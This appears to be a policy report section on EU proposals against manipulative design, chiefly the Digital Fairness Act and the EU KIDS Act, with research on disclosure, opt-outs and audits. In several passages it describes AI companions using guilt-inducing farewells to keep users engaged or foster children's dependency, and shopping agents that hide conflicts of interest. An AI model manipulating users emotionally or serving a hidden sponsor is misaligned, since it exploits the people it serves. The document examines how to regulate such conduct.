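The most important new proposal is the EU's Digital Fairness Act (DFA). It would ban buttons that shame people for refusing, like the one in case D, but a company could probably still time an advert for when an adult is sad, as in case C. A second EU proposal aims to stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent on them. Voluntary standards from engineers and UNESCO cover more kinds of emotional influence.

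### A ban on manipulative interfaces

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (DFA) on 11 November 2026 to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD). The proposal keeps the directive's rules on misleading and aggressive selling and adds new ones for digital markets. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state, instead of through 27 national laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply a year after the regulation enters into force.

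The regulation would also apply to ordinary shops, which is why Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call its title a misnomer. But its new ban on manipulative design (Article 10) covers only online interfaces, so the manager in case A could keep playing slow music.

Article 10 would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows the Digital Services Act's ban on dark patterns, which covers only platforms. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, including a shop that sells its own coats on its own website.

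According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, the proposal describes dark patterns as interfaces whose design deceives or manipulates consumers. This description doesn't explain what "manipulate" means, so courts would have to decide. A judge who saw manipulation as hidden influence would ask what customers could see, while one who agreed with Klenk would want the company's records of how it chose the design.

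Article 3(3) would confirm that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", as the Commission's guidance already suggests. This would help a regulator in case E, where the companion's guilt-inducing reply takes up the user's time rather than their money.

### Ten blacklisted tricks

The DFA would also ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances, so a regulator wouldn't have to show that a particular use was likely to affect anyone's decision. The button "No, I don't like saving money" fits one of the ten, which Dolejš describes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* as presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice.

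This would change the outcome of case D more than any other, because a seller could no longer argue that careful shoppers ignore the silly wording. If the trick is weak, banning it won't prevent much harm, but the ban would barely burden honest businesses, because a button that reads "No, thanks" gives customers the same choice.

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Digital Fairness Act* that the list also covers false low-stock claims and nagging pop-ups. Dolejš describes the stock item more broadly, as creating the impression that goods are scarce. A truthful notice that only two coats remain also creates that impression, so whether the rule covers such notices depends on its exact wording. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, gave a false claim as the example, which suggests that truthful notices would remain lawful.

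The Commission could add dark patterns to the blacklist without a new law, and might do so for guilt-inducing farewells if evidence of harm grew. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the rest of the blacklist, so that the Commission could also respond to new tricks in physical shops.

### Who counts as vulnerable?

If a practice targets vulnerable people, courts can judge it by its effect on them. Article 5(3) of the DFA would reword the UCPD's test of who is vulnerable. Besides age, credulity and disability, the test would cover any misfortune or other circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

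Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that being vulnerable would apparently no longer be enough for protection. Exhaustion or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure even when it isn't a grave misfortune.

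The new wording would probably help someone whose partner has just died, because a court could ask how the practice affects bereaved people, but it probably wouldn't help someone who is having a bad evening. Bad evenings presumably account for most sad listening sessions, so a company that timed adverts to sadness would still make most of its extra sales to people the law treats as average.

### The missing ban on exploiting moods

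Article 12 of the DFA would stop traders from using profiling to target adverts at people they are reasonably certain are minors. It would also stop them from using special categories of data, such as health data, to target adverts at anyone. These rules already apply to online platforms, and the DFA would extend them to other traders.

In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves this out, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Ströbele Romero reports that a Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a lawful business model. A service that guessed from an adult's playlists that they were sad, without inferring depression or another health condition, would therefore probably comply with Article 12.

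The proposal is stricter about prices. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. In the earlier invented example, only 28% of the detector's flags were right. A seller that used those flags to charge sad people more would make money on average, without having the reasonable certainty about any one customer that the ban requires.

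Traders also wouldn't have to process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects customers' privacy, but it gives traders a reason to use systems that predict purchases without labelling anyone's mood. A rule against using data in ways that exploit low moods would have to cover how a system uses its signals, whatever those signals are called.

### Off switches for compulsive features

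Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. An AI companion's reply to a goodbye might count as one of these interactions. If so, users could turn off the hints and pleas.

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Virkkunen argues that many adults like some of them, such as streaks for exercising or learning a language. This is a reasonable defence of offering streaks but a weaker one of leaving them on by default, because someone who wants a streak can turn it on.

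Two members of the European Parliament criticised the choice, according to Ströbele Romero. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat, thinks the features should be off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the DFA for the Greens, expects the rule to produce another "stupid cookie banner". In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. That figure leaves out people who opposed action, so it doesn't show what most Europeans want.

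Companies could also make the off switch unpleasant to use. Article 29 would ban interface designs that undermine the new rules, so an app couldn't ask "Do you really want to give up on your goals?" each time someone tried to turn off a streak. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the law to make clear that a feature can be unlawful manipulation even if it has an off switch.

### Shopping agents with a second employer

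Some people may stop seeing emotional designs because software agents shop for them. Under Article 26, customers would have to choose, when first using such an agent, whether to approve every purchase, only some or none. The agent would also have to disclose any conflict of interest, such as a merchant paying its provider for proposing a purchase, and ask for approval even if the customer had chosen to approve none. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, calls this rule on conflicts of interest the sharpest clause.

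Disclosure and approval may not be enough if the agent is also persuasive. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 56% of people using a persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. They made the final choice themselves, much as customers do when approving a purchase.

A chatbot that only recommends products might also fall outside Article 26, which covers software that can make decisions with legal effects, such as entering into a contract. The general bans on deception and manipulative interfaces could still apply.

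### Fines, and who objects

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for certain infringements that affect many member states. Its impact assessment estimates that the new measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 per person in the EU. The estimate covers far more than emotional design, since the DFA also deals with subscriptions and influencers, among other things.

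Industry groups mostly object that the EU already has enough rules. Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, makes this argument for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Three retail associations want lawmakers to focus on enforcement and real gaps in the law, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). SMEunited, which represents small businesses, warns in another EUbusiness release that overlapping requirements would create legal uncertainty and compliance costs.

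Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but argues that such design still spreads because regulators must make complex assessments to prove unfairness. The blacklist addresses this problem, but the broad ban in Article 10 doesn't, because a small shop and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a page is manipulative.

*Digital Fairness Act* (Steininger, 2026) describes an outcry from the games industry over proposed rules that affect the core of the free-to-play business. The rules would ban paid loot boxes, which contain random rewards, for under-18s and let every player disable them. If free games depend on selling chances to win, the rules will probably reduce their revenue, but that dependence also makes it harder to argue that loot boxes are a harmless extra.

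The law firm Goodwin (2025) noted that emotion recognition remains permissible and that the Digital Services Act largely leaves out streaming, dating and fitness apps. The DFA would only partly close this gap, because its Article 10 would cover how those apps present choices to users but would not ban them from inferring moods.

### Children and artificial friends

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, is stricter about AI companions. Providers whose companions are accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The duty would also apply to certain general-purpose chatbots. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Virkkunen said that chatbots would no longer be able to act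 as "human friends" to minors.

The rule covers the design of the relationship as well as individual messages. A companion that told a 14-year-old it would be lonely without them would probably break the rule, whether or not the child stayed. An adult who had confided in the same companion for years would have to rely on the DFA or existing law.

Including general chatbots makes sense because children confide in them too. In a survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they used it to confide (Galissaire, 2026, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*). The proposal sets a minimum age for social media but takes a different approach to chatbots, so the design rules matter more for chatbots.

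Roeingh asks how a provider could test for dependency, which may take months to appear. A provider could give some new users a warm but undemanding companion and others one that talks about missing them, then compare how the two groups were sleeping and how often they saw friends after three months. Running that experiment on children would be hard to justify. Providers could test adults first, but children may become attached more easily.

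### Standards for designers

Designers can also adopt rules before any law requires them. Mohammad's ethics sheet on emotion recognition lists 50 considerations for people who build or study such systems. These include why they want to automate the task, who could misuse the system and whether they need to judge individuals at all. The last is useful for advertisers, who often only need to know how a crowd reacts and so don't need to store anyone's mood.

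In 2024 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7014, a standard on "emulated empathy". It covers systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions and similar states, so it applies to both a mood detector and an AI companion that pretends to be sad. The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition don't cover a text companion that only pretends to have emotions. But IEEE standards are voluntary, and the companies whose companions are most manipulative when users say goodbye are probably not the most willing to adopt this one.

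The documentation for at least one affective music recommender lists manipulation as a prohibited misuse. Naming the forbidden acts would be more useful, since people disagree about what counts as manipulation. Compliance with a clause such as "Do not use inferred moods to choose, time or price adverts" would be much easier to check.

### Brain signals and mental privacy

Proposals on neurotechnology, meaning devices that measure or alter nervous system activity, are meant to protect mental states more directly. In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed new human rights, including mental privacy and cognitive liberty. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data it had collected from former senator Guido Girardi.

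UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for protection of mental privacy and covers neural data and some other data that can reveal mental states. It also addresses marketing to people while they sleep, a much more remote risk than an advert after a sad song.

Song recommenders that respond to brain signals, such as EE-Motion, already exist as demonstrations. Rules on neural data could restrict a shop that used one to sell headphones, but they might not cover a service that reached the same conclusion about a listener from skipped songs. California's privacy law, for example, counts neural data as sensitive, but its definition of neural data excludes information inferred from non-neural data.

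Special protection for brain signals can still be justified, because people can't easily control them and they may reveal things a playlist wouldn't. But it is a poor substitute for a rule about how companies sell. If it is wrong to wait until someone is miserable to advertise to them, it is wrong whether the company detected their mood with a headband or from the songs they played. UNESCO's broader wording comes closer to reflecting this.

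### Does disclosure weaken the influence?

These proposals rely on four remedies, which would require different things of the music service in case C.

| Remedy | What the service would have to do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell listeners that it timed the advert to their apparent mood |
| Off switch | Let listeners turn the timing off |
| Limit on objectives | Stop using listening data to find the moments when sad people buy most |
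| Outright ban | Stop timing adverts to low moods, even for listeners who don't object |

Disclosure is the easiest of these proposals to adopt, and the experiments on mood suggest it might work, because people sometimes corrected for a mood once they noticed its source. But people in those experiments learned that the feeling was irrelevant, which they wouldn't learn from a notice such as "We chose this advert using your listening history".

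Other influences often still work after people are told about them. In a 2015 experiment, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to choose their preferred end-of-life medical care, with one option already selected as the default. The default affected their choices even when the researchers told them about it. Mary Steffel and colleagues found in 2016 that disclosing the purpose of a default did little to reduce its effect, apparently because people didn't know how to correct for it. Asking them to state reasons for and against the options reduced the effect more.

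Neither experiment concerned emotion. A 2025 study by Fabio Carrella and colleagues is a closer comparison. They showed people political adverts matched to their personalities, and people still found the matched adverts more persuasive when warned about the targeting. However, the study did not measure whether the adverts changed votes, and it tested targeting by personality, which is more stable than mood.

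Disclosure can weaken an advert when people dislike what they learn. Tami Kim, Kate Barasz and Leslie John reported in 2019 that adverts became less effective when people learned that a company had inferred something about them or tracked them on other sites. Explaining more acceptable uses of data didn't have this effect. A notice saying "You are seeing this because you seem sad" might therefore put many people off, so companies would probably choose vaguer wording.

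Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make the adviser behave worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in jars with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Software has no conscience for disclosure to ease, but a system that learns from sales could also respond to a warning label by finding more persuasive wording.

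### Off switches, objectives and bans

An off switch can work for people who use it. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2022) gave American smartphone users a tool for limiting their own screen time, and their use of several popular apps fell by about 16%, which suggests that many wanted help to stop. But these users had joined a study and received the tool directly, whereas people who have to find the setting on the third page of a menu may never change it.

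The default matters even more for mood-timed adverts, because few people will look for a way to turn off something they don't know exists. If the feature were off by default, they wouldn't need to. Listeners who want the bereavement group's advert to reach them at the right moment could still opt in, which fits Aylsworth's view that people differ in the influences they accept.

Limiting what companies can optimise for deals with the cause more directly. A study by Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking of posts with one based on which posts people said they wanted to see. The second ranking showed people less angry content but risked showing them more posts they already agreed with. The study was about politics and didn't measure purchases, but it shows that what a company optimises for can change which emotions its users encounter.

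Such limits are hard for outsiders to check. For example, a company could promise to maximise satisfaction but measure it by whether people keep paying. The simplest enforceable rule would ban the use of particular data for particular purposes, such as the use of listening records from the last few hours in any system that chooses or times adverts.

Outright bans suit designs that are easy to describe and have little honest use, such as confirmshaming and false claims about stock. The most effective farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment is harder to ban, because "before you go, I want to say one more thing" is sometimes useful. A ban on exploiting sadness could similarly cover both the "treat yourself" advert and the bereavement group's advert, so lawmakers would need an exception for adverts shown to people who agreed to the timing in advance.

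### An audit with the feature on and off

A regulator could learn a lot about a feature by switching it off for some users. The test of mood-timed adverts described earlier would show whether the timing increased sales. An audit should also check whether people were glad they had made their purchases.

The auditor would randomly divide users into three groups. The first would receive timed adverts, the second the same number of adverts at random times, and the third timed adverts with a plain explanation of the timing. The second group's times need to be random because a system that could use recent songs might still reach sad listeners. After a month, the auditor would count purchases and returns and ask a random sample of buyers whether they regretted buying.

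Suppose each group has a million users. Those who get adverts at random times buy 20,000 products, and 10% of the buyers regret it. Those who get timed adverts buy 22,000, and 12% regret it. A company could point out that regret barely changed. But most of these people would have bought the product anyway, so the auditor should look at the extra purchases:

*Share of extra purchases regretted = (22,000 × 12% − 20,000 × 10%) ÷ (22,000 − 20,000) = 640 ÷ 2,000 = 32%*

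People would regret nearly a third of the purchases that the timing added. This calculation assumes that the timing only added purchases and didn't change how people felt about the ones they would have made anyway. It also needs a large survey. With about 3,800 answers from each group, the auditor could detect the rise in regret about 80% of the time, but the share of added purchases that people regretted could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%.

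Buyers may feel no regret because they never learned how the advert reached them. The auditor could therefore explain the advert's timing to a random half of the buyers before asking about regret, and ask separately whether they minded the method. Someone might be happy with the scarf and still object to how the company sold it. The third group would show whether an explanation at the time of the advert reduced the extra sales, the regret or neither.

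The same method would work for an AI companion. Half of its users would get a neutral farewell and the other half would get the usual replies. The next day, the auditor would ask both groups whether they wished they had stopped sooner. If a company already uses these replies, switching them off for half of its users exposes nobody to a new risk. Before seeing any results, the regulator should set the questions and the level of regret that would count against the feature.
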